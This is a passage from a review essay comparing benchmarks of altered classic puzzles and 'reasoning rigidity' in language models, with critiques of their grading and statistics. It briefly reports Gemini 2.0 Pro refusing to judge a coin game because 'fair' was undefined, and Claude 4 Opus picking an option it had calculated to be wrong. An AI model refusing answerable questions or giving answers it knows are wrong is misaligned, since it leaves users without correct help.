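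| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better on the controls than on the trivialized puzzles, by 5 points (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o). That fits the view that familiar wording causes some of the errors.

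The size of the effect is harder to trust, because the selection favoured the controls. The editors kept a trivialized puzzle only if large models failed it. For the controls, they had o1 or a Gemini Flash model rewrite the puzzle, and kept the rewrite only if the same model then solved it. As with Hakim's 115 problems, choosing questions by how models performed on them could produce part of the gap. Applying the same filter to both sets would remove this problem.

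Reasoning training doesn't seem to give a clear advantage on trivialized puzzles. o1 scored 50%, below the 55% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached without thinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 36%, below plain Gemini 2.0 Flash at 53%. Malek and colleagues list Flash Thinking among the models that did better on these puzzles because of thinking, but in this table only GPT-4o scored lower than Flash Thinking.

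With 64 puzzles, though, chance can move a score a long way:

standard error of a score near 50% = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 64) = 0.0625, or about 6 points

The 95% margin is therefore about 12 points either side of a single model's score, and about 17 points for the difference between two models if their errors are independent. The 5-point gap between o1 and Claude is three puzzles, which is very weak evidence of a real difference. The 17-point gap between the two Gemini models is 11 puzzles, right at the margin. Since all the models answered the same questions, comparing them puzzle by puzzle would be more sensitive, but that would require each model's results on individual puzzles as well as the totals.

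The fame of the puzzles probably doesn't explain the difference between the two Gemini models. They scored almost the same on the originals (66% and 67%), but Flash Thinking scored 22 points lower on the controls, where the wording is new. It evidently had trouble with easy questions in general, or with giving its answer in a form the checker accepted.

The grading may be unreliable throughout the table. When people graded the full set of 97 originals, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6 wrong. Its 72% here means about 18 wrong out of 64, which is impossible if the same answers were graded the same way. o1's scores on the originals conflict in the same way. Either the models answered the puzzles again or the checker was stricter than the human graders. The ranking of o1 and Claude depends on which set of scores is used, and the human grades on all 97 puzzles are the better evidence.

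### Which puzzles each model solved

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested six closed models on altered puzzles and reported which puzzles each model solved, which allows the comparison that Unpuzzles doesn't. Their Phantom Recall set has 25 well-known puzzles and 149 variants, each with a different answer from the original. Three people graded the answers. o3 got 59.7% of the variants right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

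The paper then compares "Thinking" with "Non-Thinking" for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The totals of correct answers show that each comparison is between two separate models, although the paper treats each pair as one model with two settings. "Thinking" ChatGPT got 89 variants right and "Non-Thinking" ChatGPT got 44, exactly the totals for o3 and GPT-4o. The Gemini and Claude totals also match those of separate models.

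| Models that the totals match | Both right | Only the "Thinking" model right | Only the "Non-Thinking" model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 37 | 25 | 43 |

o3 solved nearly everything that GPT-4o solved and 48 variants more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10-point lead is a different kind of result. It solved 33 variants that Flash missed, and missed 18 that Flash solved. If the two were equally good, their 51 disagreements would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 33 to 18 would happen about 5% of the time. Claude's split of 37 to 25 could easily be chance. Even these estimates are too confident, because the variants come from only 25 puzzles, and a model that falls for one variant of a puzzle will often fall for the others.

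The Gemini comparison is also a poor test of reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a thinking mode too, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report whether they turned it off. Pro and Flash also differ in more than the length of their reasoning. The Claude comparison has a similar problem because the two models are from different generations.

Some of the answers printed in the paper are clear recitations. In a familiar puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each sets off along an edge in a random direction. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in 2 of the 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so a collision is impossible. The GPT, Gemini and Claude answers were all 3/4. One of them explicitly treated the phrase as "randomly pick a direction",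 which is a case of reasoning rigidity.

Other items are less convincing. In a riddle about a condemned man, one of three rooms holds lions that haven't eaten in three years and so must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days, and the models wrongly insisted that the lions would be dead or harmless. But the official answer is a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", apparently because a fire in a fireplace is safe. A careful reader could reject that room too. Items like this lower every model's score, so not all of the 40% that o3 got wrong comes from reciting the original answers.

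Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a warning prompt on five open models, and all five improved. The prompt told the models to read the problem twice, work step by step and check the result, and not to use memorized solutions or unstated assumptions.

| Open model | Ordinary prompt | Warning prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% | 5.4 |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% | 10.1 |
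| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% | 4.7 |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% | 6.7 |

The gains are 7 to 15 more variants solved. Some of these models could clearly solve puzzles they had been getting wrong, but most of the errors remained. The prompt also went through many revisions in response to errors on test problems, so it may work less well on puzzles not used in those revisions.

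Qwen wrote by far the longest reasoning when it was wrong, averaging 51 steps compared with 5 for Llama. The paper takes this as a sign that longer reasoning doesn't lead to better answers. But Qwen was also the most accurate of the five models, and the paper counts steps only in wrong answers, so its figures can't show whether long reasoning helped or hurt.

### School problems with a changed condition

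The gains for reasoning-trained models nearly disappear in RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test from ByteDance. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 people collect simple puzzles and school problems, then change a condition, not just the numbers, so that the old method no longer worked. This produced 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

One problem involves a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water, on a river that flows at 3 km/h. In the original, the boat sails downstream for 8 hours at 18 km/h, covers 144 km, and needs 12 hours to return at 12 km/h. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream for 8 hours at the river's speed, covers 24 km, and needs only 2 hours to return. o1 still calculated 144 km and 12 hours. It made the same error when the problem described the boat as "floating" instead of drifting, but detected the change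 when the problem used both words.

Each model answered every question five times. The table gives average scores, in percent, for some of the models. For the fourth column, the prompt stated that the problem contained no mistakes and that the model should follow the problem's literal meaning. The last column covers only the 32 altered problems that have no solution, asked without that instruction.

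| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with literal-reading instruction | Altered, no solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 27.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 13.1 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 | 6.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 18.7 | 27.3 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 10.6 |
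| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 | 2.5 |

o1 had the best score on the altered problems, but it was only 8.6 points ahead of GPT-4o and about 3 ahead of GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning-trained model. R1 was 14.6 points better than V3 on the originals and just 3.9 better on the altered versions. With 158 problems, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so R1's lead on the altered versions may not be real.

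R1's accuracy fell by 63.8 points from the original problems to the altered ones, while V3's fell by 53.2. By this measure, R1, the reasoning-trained model, looks less robust, even though it answered slightly more of the altered problems correctly. Its drop was larger only because it scored higher on the originals. For someone asking an altered question, accuracy on altered questions matters more than the size of the drop.

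The models may have taken some of the changes for typing errors. For example, a problem that asks when two cars will meet if they leave different cities and drive away from each other looks like a textbook misprint. The literal-reading instruction tests this explanation, and it raised o1's score by 11 points and R1's by less than 4. Most errors remained, so this explanation can account for only part of the problem. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. In one case, the model refused to judge whether a coin game was fair because the question hadn't defined "fair".

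R1 was especially hard to correct on the unsolvable problems. When Yan and colleagues combined the literal-reading instruction with an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4o's score rose to 46.9%, o1's to 41.3% and V3's to 21.3%, but R1's only to 11.3%. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning rewarded R1 for reaching a known final answer, which could teach a model to treat every problem as solvable.

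Another weakness of the study is that GPT-4o graded the answers. The grading prompt had to forbid it from questioning the official solution, because otherwise it objected to the altered problem instead of the wrong answer. Malek and colleagues also tried language models as graders, and the models often marked correct answers to trivialized puzzles as wrong because the reasoning differed from the original solution. A grader that relies on a memorized solution can therefore lower the score of a model that solves the altered puzzle correctly. Giving the grader official solutions reduces that risk, but having people grade a sample of the answers would show how much of it remains.

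### Why o1 gained so much more in one study

Malek and colleagues tested the December 17, 2024 version of o1 on Unpuzzles, and Yan and colleagues tested the same version on RoR-Bench. It beat GPT-4o by 40 points on Unpuzzles and by 8.6 on RoR-Bench. Nearly all of the difference between these leads comes from o1's own scores, which were 59.8% on Unpuzzles and 29.9% on RoR-Bench. GPT-4o's scores were similar, at 19.6% and 21.3%, although the studies used different versions of it.

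Without the 32 unsolvable problems, o1 would score about 34% on RoR-Bench and GPT-4o about 25%, which is almost the same difference as before, so those problems aren't the cause. The typing-error explanation explains slightly more, since the instruction to read problems literally widens o1's lead to 13 points, but that is still far from 40 points.

The kind of alteration may matter more. A model can often solve a trivialized puzzle by trying the obvious thing, such as pairing the purple and yellow chameleons, and a long trace gives it many chances to do so. In the boat problem, the old method still produces a sensible number, so nothing in the calculation prompts the model to reread the word "drifting". This is conjecture, and the studies also differ in language and in who graded the answers. Running both sets in both languages, with human graders, would help show which of these differences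 matters.

Rankings can change even more between tests. Qwen 2.5 7B beat GPT-4o by 20 points on Phantom Recall and came last on RoR-Bench. A result from one set of altered puzzles, even a large one, doesn't reliably predict results on another.

### Progress between releases

The Unpuzzles scores also show how much models can improve between releases without reasoning training. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 20.6 points higher on the trivialized puzzles than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Malek and colleagues class both as ordinary models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, scored 20.7 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its training for the thinking mode may have contributed. These gains are about half as large as the gain from GPT-4o to o1. Better general training or altered puzzles in later models' training data could account for a good part of o1's advantage.

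V3 and R1 are a closer match because they share a base model, but only Yan and colleagues tested both, on the benchmark where reasoning-trained models gained least. Running V3 on the 97 trivialized puzzles would cost little and help explain R1's score of 59.8%. A V3 score near GPT-4o's 19.6% would mean that most of R1's score came from the training that produced it, while a score near 50% would mean that most of it came from the base model.

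Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers the closest comparison because the same model ran with thinking on and off. On RoR-Bench, it scored 1.8 points lower on the altered problems with thinking on, a difference within the range of chance. Jang and colleagues found that thinking made the error more common.

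## The same model with its thinking mode on and off

If a model with a thinking mode gives a memorized answer to an altered problem, the obvious check is to ask again with thinking off. Jang and colleagues ran this comparison on four models using their own test set, ReasoningTrap. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a marker in the prompt template controls whether the model thinks first, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that the internal circuits used in the two modes largely overlap. Because the parameters stay the same, any real difference in scores should come from the text the model writes before answering.

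### How the test set was built

ReasoningTrap has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzle questions. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five altered versions of each of 90 AIME problems and 130 hard problems from MATH500, a standard test set. o4-mini then checked that each version was valid, solvable and different from the original, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed the results. This left 34 AIME and 50 MATH500 problems from the 1,100 candidates.

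The 80 puzzle questions are variations on ten puzzle concepts. Most are trivialized puzzles. One asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. Another states that 12 coins are identical but that one is rumoured to be heavier, and asks which is heavier. Where a change allowed several answers, the question also includes an instruction to find the simplest valid one.

Unlike Unpuzzles, Jang and colleagues' set wasn't limited to problems that large models had failed, which makes it fairer to the ordinary models. In the main experiments, each model answered every question 16 times.

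### The infertile rabbits

The rabbit puzzle shows how a model can read a problem correctly and then abandon that reading during a long trace. Fibonacci's original starts with one newborn pair of rabbits. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the monthly totals are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the total stays at one pair.

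An ordinary model gave that answer, but the reasoning-trained one dismissed it and treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile. This one-word misreading turned the altered puzzle back into the original, in which newborn rabbits are temporarily infertile, and the Fibonacci sequence then followed correctly.

This is the error that Jang and colleagues call reasoning rigidity. (*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 paper, uses the term for something else, namely whether a model's written steps have any effect on its answer.)

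Psychologists use the term "mental set" for a similar habit in people, who tend to keep using a method that worked before when a simpler one is available. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three ordinary models on sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the two sevens cancel. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from two out of six to four out of six, but its correct answers took three steps instead of one. With so few sums, this result only illustrates that written reasoning can improve accuracy while making the method less direct.

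### Contamination ratio and p-pass@1

To measure how much of the original solution enters a trace, Jang and colleagues split the trace into paragraphs and convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They also embed the solutions to the original and altered problems. They compute the cosine similarity between each paragraph and each solution, which is higher when the two texts are closer in meaning.

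contamination ratio = number of paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ total number of paragraphs

Here is an invented trace for the rabbit puzzle, with invented similarities.

| Paragraph of the trace | Similarity to original solution | Similarity to altered solution | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rabbits can never breed | 0.42 | 0.78 | Altered |
| That would make the question trivial | 0.45 | 0.58 | Altered |
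| Perhaps they can't breed in the first month | 0.66 | 0.52 | Original |
| Each total is the sum of the previous two | 0.84 | 0.31 | Original |
| The totals are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 0.80 | 0.29 | Original |

Three of the five paragraphs are closer to the original solution, so the contamination ratio is 60%.

The second measure is p-pass@1, introduced earlier:

p-pass@1 = (c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + c_N p_N) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

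For each attempt, c is 1 if the answer is correct, and p is 1 if a judge decides that the trace reflects the conditions. Otherwise each is 0. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that are correct, and p-pass@1 is the share correct among attempts that pass the judge, or 0 if none pass. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the rabbit puzzle. Twelve pass the judge, and 6 of those are correct, as is 1 of the other 4. Then pass@1 is 7/16, or 44%, and p-pass@1 is 6/12, or 50%. The share that passes the judge, which the paper calls the perception score, is 12/16, or 75%.

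Jang and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when the contamination ratio was below about 40%, but dropped sharply above that. In wrong attempts, contamination increased as the trace went on. They conclude that the model gets trapped in the wrong line of reasoning. A low ratio is harmless on this account because a model can try the familiar method for a few paragraphs and then reject it.

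However, the threshold doesn't show that contamination causes the errors. If the model settles on the Fibonacci sequence early in a trace, it will spend the remaining paragraphs working it out, so the trace's ratio is high because the model has already gone wrong. Interrupting traces at different levels of contamination would be a better test.

### What happened with thinking on

The table gives pass@1 scores in percent. "Without" means thinking mode off in the first four rows and an ordinary model in the others.

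| Model or pair | Puzzles, without | Puzzles, with | AIME, without | AIME, with | MATH500, without | MATH500, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 47.0 | 38.0 |
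| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 34.8 |
| ChatGPT-4o and o3-mini | 58.6 | 39.2 | 33.8 | 22.8 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini | 58.6 | 29.5 | 33.8 | 19.1 | 38.0 | 26.5 |

Only one of the 24 comparisons favours reasoning, the 8-point gain on puzzles from Qwen2.5-32B to QwQ-32B. The losses vary widely. Both Qwen3 models lost over 25 points on the puzzles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 20 points on the puzzles but only 4 on each set of mathematics problems. Much of the evidence against thinking mode therefore comes from the Qwen3 family.

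Model size made little difference on the puzzles. Qwen3-235B has about seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, yet their scores were within about 3 points with thinking off and within 1 point with it on. On the mathematics, thinking lowered the larger model's score more, leaving it 7 to 9 points behind the smaller one. That gap could be due to chance, because each score has a reported margin of error of about 5 to 6 points.

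The puzzle scores are limited evidence because the puzzles cover only ten concepts. A model that misreads one version of a puzzle will probably misread other versions of it, and asking each question 16 times doesn't add new puzzles. If thinking made Qwen3-235B fail every version of three of the ten, its score could fall by about as much as it did. Separate scores for each concept would show whether the drop occurs across most concepts or only a few.

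### Faulty problems and a lenient judge

Jang and colleagues print six of the mathematics problems with their official answers, and three are faulty. One asks for the real solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that x isn't 1. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3.

In another, the letters a to i stand for the numbers 1 to 9, with a to f consecutive, and the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The official answer is 1/36. Taking 2, 3 and 5 for a, b and c, and 1, 4 and 6 for d, e and f, gives a smaller value:

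(30 − 24) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84

The third asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so no least value exists.

These six may not be typical of all 84. But on the first two, being thorough makes a model less likely to match the official answer. A model that answers briefly might leave −1 in, while one that answers at length is more likely to check it and rule it out. Such faults could make thinking look worse than it is.

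Grading by exact match causes another problem. Original AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easy to match, while the altered versions can have answers such as 264(√749 − 7)/√851. A model that writes the same number in another form may be marked wrong. That would lower scores on the altered problems in both modes, and could explain some of the drop from the originals.

The official answers to a few puzzles are also debatable. In one, a secret scroll is at a known position in a row of scrolls, and the solver must give the fewest inspections needed to find it. The official answer is one, but a careful reader could say zero.

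Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, removed ambiguous and near-duplicate items before reusing the set, leaving 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. On the cleaned puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a later and much smaller model than Qwen3-32B, scored 73.3%. Better training may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that the 37% scores in the original study depend heavily on which items are included. Lee and colleagues didn't test any model with thinking off, and there seems to be no published repeat of the on/off comparison on either version of the set, so nobody knows whether the large Qwen3 losses would remain on the cleaned set.

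The judge behind p-pass@1 creates a separate bias. The paper describes it as checking whether a model has perceived the conditions, but the prompt has GPT-4o mini check whether any part of the output resembles any step of the correct solution. A long trace has more chances to include such a step, even though the judge reads only the first 15 paragraphs. Wrong answers are therefore more likely to stay in the calculation when their traces are long. The judge passed 97.4% of Qwen3-235B's attempts on the puzzles with thinking on and 86.2% with it off.

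This bias can reverse a result. From Qwen2.5-32B to QwQ-32B, pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 30.2% to 38.4%, but p-pass@1 fell from 40.9% to 39.1%. The choice of measure also reversed the result when Jang and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with six reasoning models. The ordinary models usually won by p-pass@1, but four of the six reasoning models did better on the altered AIME problems by pass@1. In another comparison, of five training methods at 7 billion parameters, all five reasoning models did worse than the ordinary one on AIME even by pass@1, though two did better on MATH500. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning makes rigidity worse, but the evidence is less one-sided by pass@1, the measure that matters to someone who wants a correct answer.

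The results for OpenAI's models are even weaker evidence about rigidity, because the judge couldn't see their reasoning traces. That probably explains why only 39.8% of o4-mini's puzzle attempts passed. o4-mini's scores in the main results are also identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for its lowest reasoning effort. At the highest effort, its score on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% to 38.5%, level with ChatGPT-4o's. o3-mini and o4-mini also aren't known to share a base model with ChatGPT-4o, so comparing them with it can't isolate the effect of thinking.

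### Three patterns in the traces

The traces themselves are better evidence of rigidity than p-pass@1. Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in those that went wrong.

- **Interpretation overload:** the model keeps finding new readings of a plain statement and may switch between them halfway through. The rabbit puzzle is an example.
- **Input distrust:** the model assumes that the question contains a typing error or a bad translation. The trace that rejected the Tower of Hanoi statement did this.
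- **Partial attention to instructions:** the model follows only some of what it was told, usually the last or most noticeable part.

The first two patterns require a model to consider the condition and then reject it, and a short answer leaves less room for that. This would explain why long reasoning can reduce accuracy on a question whose answer is obvious.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that a reasoning model guesses an answer as soon as it reads a question, before any systematic reasoning, and tends to go back over its work if later steps contradict the guess. This may also happen with altered puzzles. The model's first guess could be the answer to the original puzzle, and correctly reading the change would then lead it to check its work repeatedly. This connection is speculative because they studied unnecessary reasoning, not altered problems.

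### Shorter traces, hints and reminders

If a reasoning trace goes wrong late, stopping it early should help. Jang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B by cutting off its reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and inserting an instruction to answer. The limits were 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens for AIME and 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 for MATH500. They also tried three hints based on patterns in the traces, telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. The model attempted each question four times in these experiments, and the scores are pass@1 in percent.

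| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or hint | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Lowest token limit | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Middle limit | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| Highest limit | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Hint 1 | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Hint 2 | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| Hint 3 | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

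The 2,000-token limit raised the score on altered AIME problems by 22 points, which supports the idea that the later part of the trace causes errors on these problems. It also lowered the score on the original problems by 44 points. Given these results, the limit would improve overall accuracy only if more than about two thirds of the questions were altered, and few users send questions like that.

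The first hint looks much more useful. It raised scores by 13 points on altered AIME problems and 10 on altered MATH500 problems, with no loss on the originals. Rigidity did continue despite the hints, as Jang and colleagues stress, but the first hint produced more than half the gain of the strictest token limit on AIME and almost all of it on MATH500. The AIME gain amounts to only four or five questions, though, because there were 34 problems.

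Lee and colleagues had less success with early stopping. Their method detects sudden jumps in the network's internal state, which they take as signs that the reasoning is changing direction. In one experiment, they ended the trace at such a jump if the model was more than 90% confident of its next token. On the cleaned mathematics problems, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's output) fell from 48.1% to 33.1%. The other two models they tested didn't improve either. Confidence is a poor reason to stop because a model can be very confident while following the wrong solution.

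Their preferred remedy is to let the model continue but insert a reminder, for example that its reasoning is shifting, when its internal state reverses direction. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.1% to 54.6%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained 2.3 points on the mathematics and 3.0 on the puzzles, but there were too few items to be sure of gains this small.

### Other comparisons of thinking on and off

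Evidence from other tests is mixed. Yan and colleagues found that thinking made little difference for either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash on RoR-Bench's altered problems.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, got a more favourable result. They wrote 1,012 questions in English and Chinese that go against what models learn in training. One of the eight types is altered classic problems. For example, two friends run at different speeds to the end of a 400-metre path, and the model must say how far each one ran. The answer is 400 metres, regardless of speed. The table gives Qwen3's scores on this type and on Question Correction, another type, which includes multiple-choice questions with no correct option.

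| Qwen3 model and language | Altered classics, ordinary | Altered classics, thinking | Question Correction, ordinary | Question Correction, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B, English | 46.8 | 40.3 | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| 235B, Chinese | 57.6 | 63.2 | 45.2 | 17.0 |
| 30B, English | 38.1 | 47.6 | 27.0 | 11.1 |
| 30B, Chinese | 49.8 | 60.2 | 34.1 | 17.8 |

On the altered classics, thinking helped in three of the four comparisons. There are only 77 such questions in each language, so no single difference is certain, but the scores show nothing like the large loss on ReasoningTrap. The paper describes these as two modes of the same model, though the names "Instruct" and "Thinking" suggest separately trained releases. If so, the comparison also includes differences in training. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge models against human scores and raised the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98%, while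 Jang and colleagues report no such check.

By contrast, thinking mode lowered scores on Question Correction in every comparison, by 16 to 29 points. In one example, a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and it weighs 100 grams once two thirds of the water is gone. The empty cup must weigh 75 grams, but the options were 25, 35, 45 and 55. In thinking mode, Claude 4 Opus calculated 75 and identified a possible fault in the question, but chose 45 as a reasonable middle value.

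*IndustryCode*, a 2026 programming benchmark, counted reasoning errors and misinterpreted problems separately for ByteDance's Doubao-1.6. With thinking on, the rate of reasoning errors fell from 11.8% to 0.8%, but the rate of misinterpreted problems rose from 15.0% to 30.4%. These were ordinary programming tasks, but if the same trade-off applies to altered puzzles, thinking would help with difficult calculations and make the model less likely to take the question as written.

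Two other studies from 2026 tested newer models on tasks less like altered puzzles. *SyntaxBench* tested operations on individual characters. Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one example, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on four easy tasks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B judge sources in both modes. The models' judgments depended on whether a source's methodology sounded proper, but hardly at all on whether its statistics were possible. Thinking didn't correct this. The study concludes that the bias exists before the reasoning begins. The stock answer to a familiar puzzle might arise equally early.

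### Why other studies found gains

Turning thinking on didn't improve the puzzle score of any of the four models that ReasoningTrap tested in both modes. This is evidence against one possible explanation for o1's 40-point lead over GPT-4o on Unpuzzles, that a long trace gives a model more chances to try the obvious answer.

A better explanation is that comparing an older ordinary model with a newer reasoning model combines two effects. ReasoningTrap's own puzzle scores show how this can happen:

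- Qwen2.5-32B: 30.2%
- Qwen3-32B with thinking off: 67.7%
- Qwen3-32B with thinking on: 37.2%

With thinking off, the newer model scored 37 points higher than the older one. Turning thinking on lowered its score by 30 points, leaving it 7 points ahead. Someone who tested only the older model and the newer one with thinking on would see the 7-point lead but miss the drop. Something similar could explain o1's lead, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because o1 has no setting that turns its reasoning off.

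Comparing separately trained models can also make reasoning look more harmful than it is. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) examined "warm restraint", a conversational quality on which reasoning models had seemed to do much worse. It compared 11 models with thinking on and off, and found that thinking made none significantly worse and improved three. The large losses appeared only between separately trained models. This objection also applies to the OpenAI rows in ReasoningTrap, but not to the Qwen3 and Claude losses.

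The choice of puzzles probably widens the disagreement. The filter used to build Unpuzzles may have put older ordinary models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o solved 19.6% of the trivialized puzzles in Unpuzzles, compared with 48.4% of the puzzle questions in ReasoningTrap. Later models therefore had more room to improve on Unpuzzles, while thinking had more room to lower scores on ReasoningTrap.

Whether thinking helps also depends on the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gave a model sums in unfamiliar number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12. Starting its reasoning with a word like "Okay" made it backtrack more and improved performance by up to 60%. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models did better than ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks, often because they recovered from errors, but did worse on LogiQA2, which it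 classes as a pattern-matching task. Checking helps in base 7 because the familiar answer, 9, can't be written in that base. In the infertile rabbits puzzle, the literal answer was already correct, and further checking gave the model a chance to replace it with a wrong one.

Different studies' results for the same models disagree less than their headline claims suggest. R1 scored 4 points above V3 on RoR-Bench and 3 points below it on ReasoningTrap's puzzles, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode lowered its score by 2 points on RoR-Bench and by 4 on each of ReasoningTrap's mathematics sets, but by 20 on ReasoningTrap's ten puzzle concepts.

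Reasoning training may therefore make a model better at altered problems even if writing a long trace makes it worse on some of them. Qwen3-32B scored 67.7% with thinking off after reasoning training, although much else had also changed since Qwen2.5. Malek and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Unpuzzles only with thinking off. Running the same 97 puzzles with thinking on would show whether thinking also hurts the model outside the ten concepts in ReasoningTrap.

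## Longer reasoning on problems that look familiar

Turning thinking on or off compares only two settings. To find out whether errors keep increasing with more reasoning, researchers vary the length of reasoning within one model. They do this in several ways, some of which give much better evidence than others about whether longer reasoning causes the errors.

### Setting the length and sorting by length

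In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues set a reasoning budget in the prompt, telling the model to use all of a specified number of tokens, up to 16,384. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. For a budget of zero, they turned thinking off in the Claude models and gave the open models an empty reasoning trace. Each model answered every question at every budget, so differences in average accuracy between budgets should be due to the budget rather than the difficulty of the questions.

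They also let the models choose the length. Each model answered each question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers from shortest to longest and computed accuracy at each rank. This method also keeps hard questions from distorting the comparison, but unlike budgets, it can't show whether the extra length caused the errors. If a model misreads a question in two of five attempts, and each misreading leads to a wrong answer and 1,000 extra tokens of checking, the two longest answers will be wrong even if stopping them early would have corrected neither.

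Critics of the test-time findings object that confusion may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites a similar hypothesis from earlier work, that short answers come from attempts that start well and long ones from attempts that start badly and are hard to correct. Reasoning budgets largely avoid this problem because researchers set them before the attempt begins.

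However, telling a model to spend 16,384 tokens on a counting question also implies that the question is hard. Gema and colleagues checked this with a third prompt that set a token budget but told the model it didn't have to use all of it. Claude models still did worse with more reasoning on the main counting task, so the instruction to use every token wasn't the only cause.

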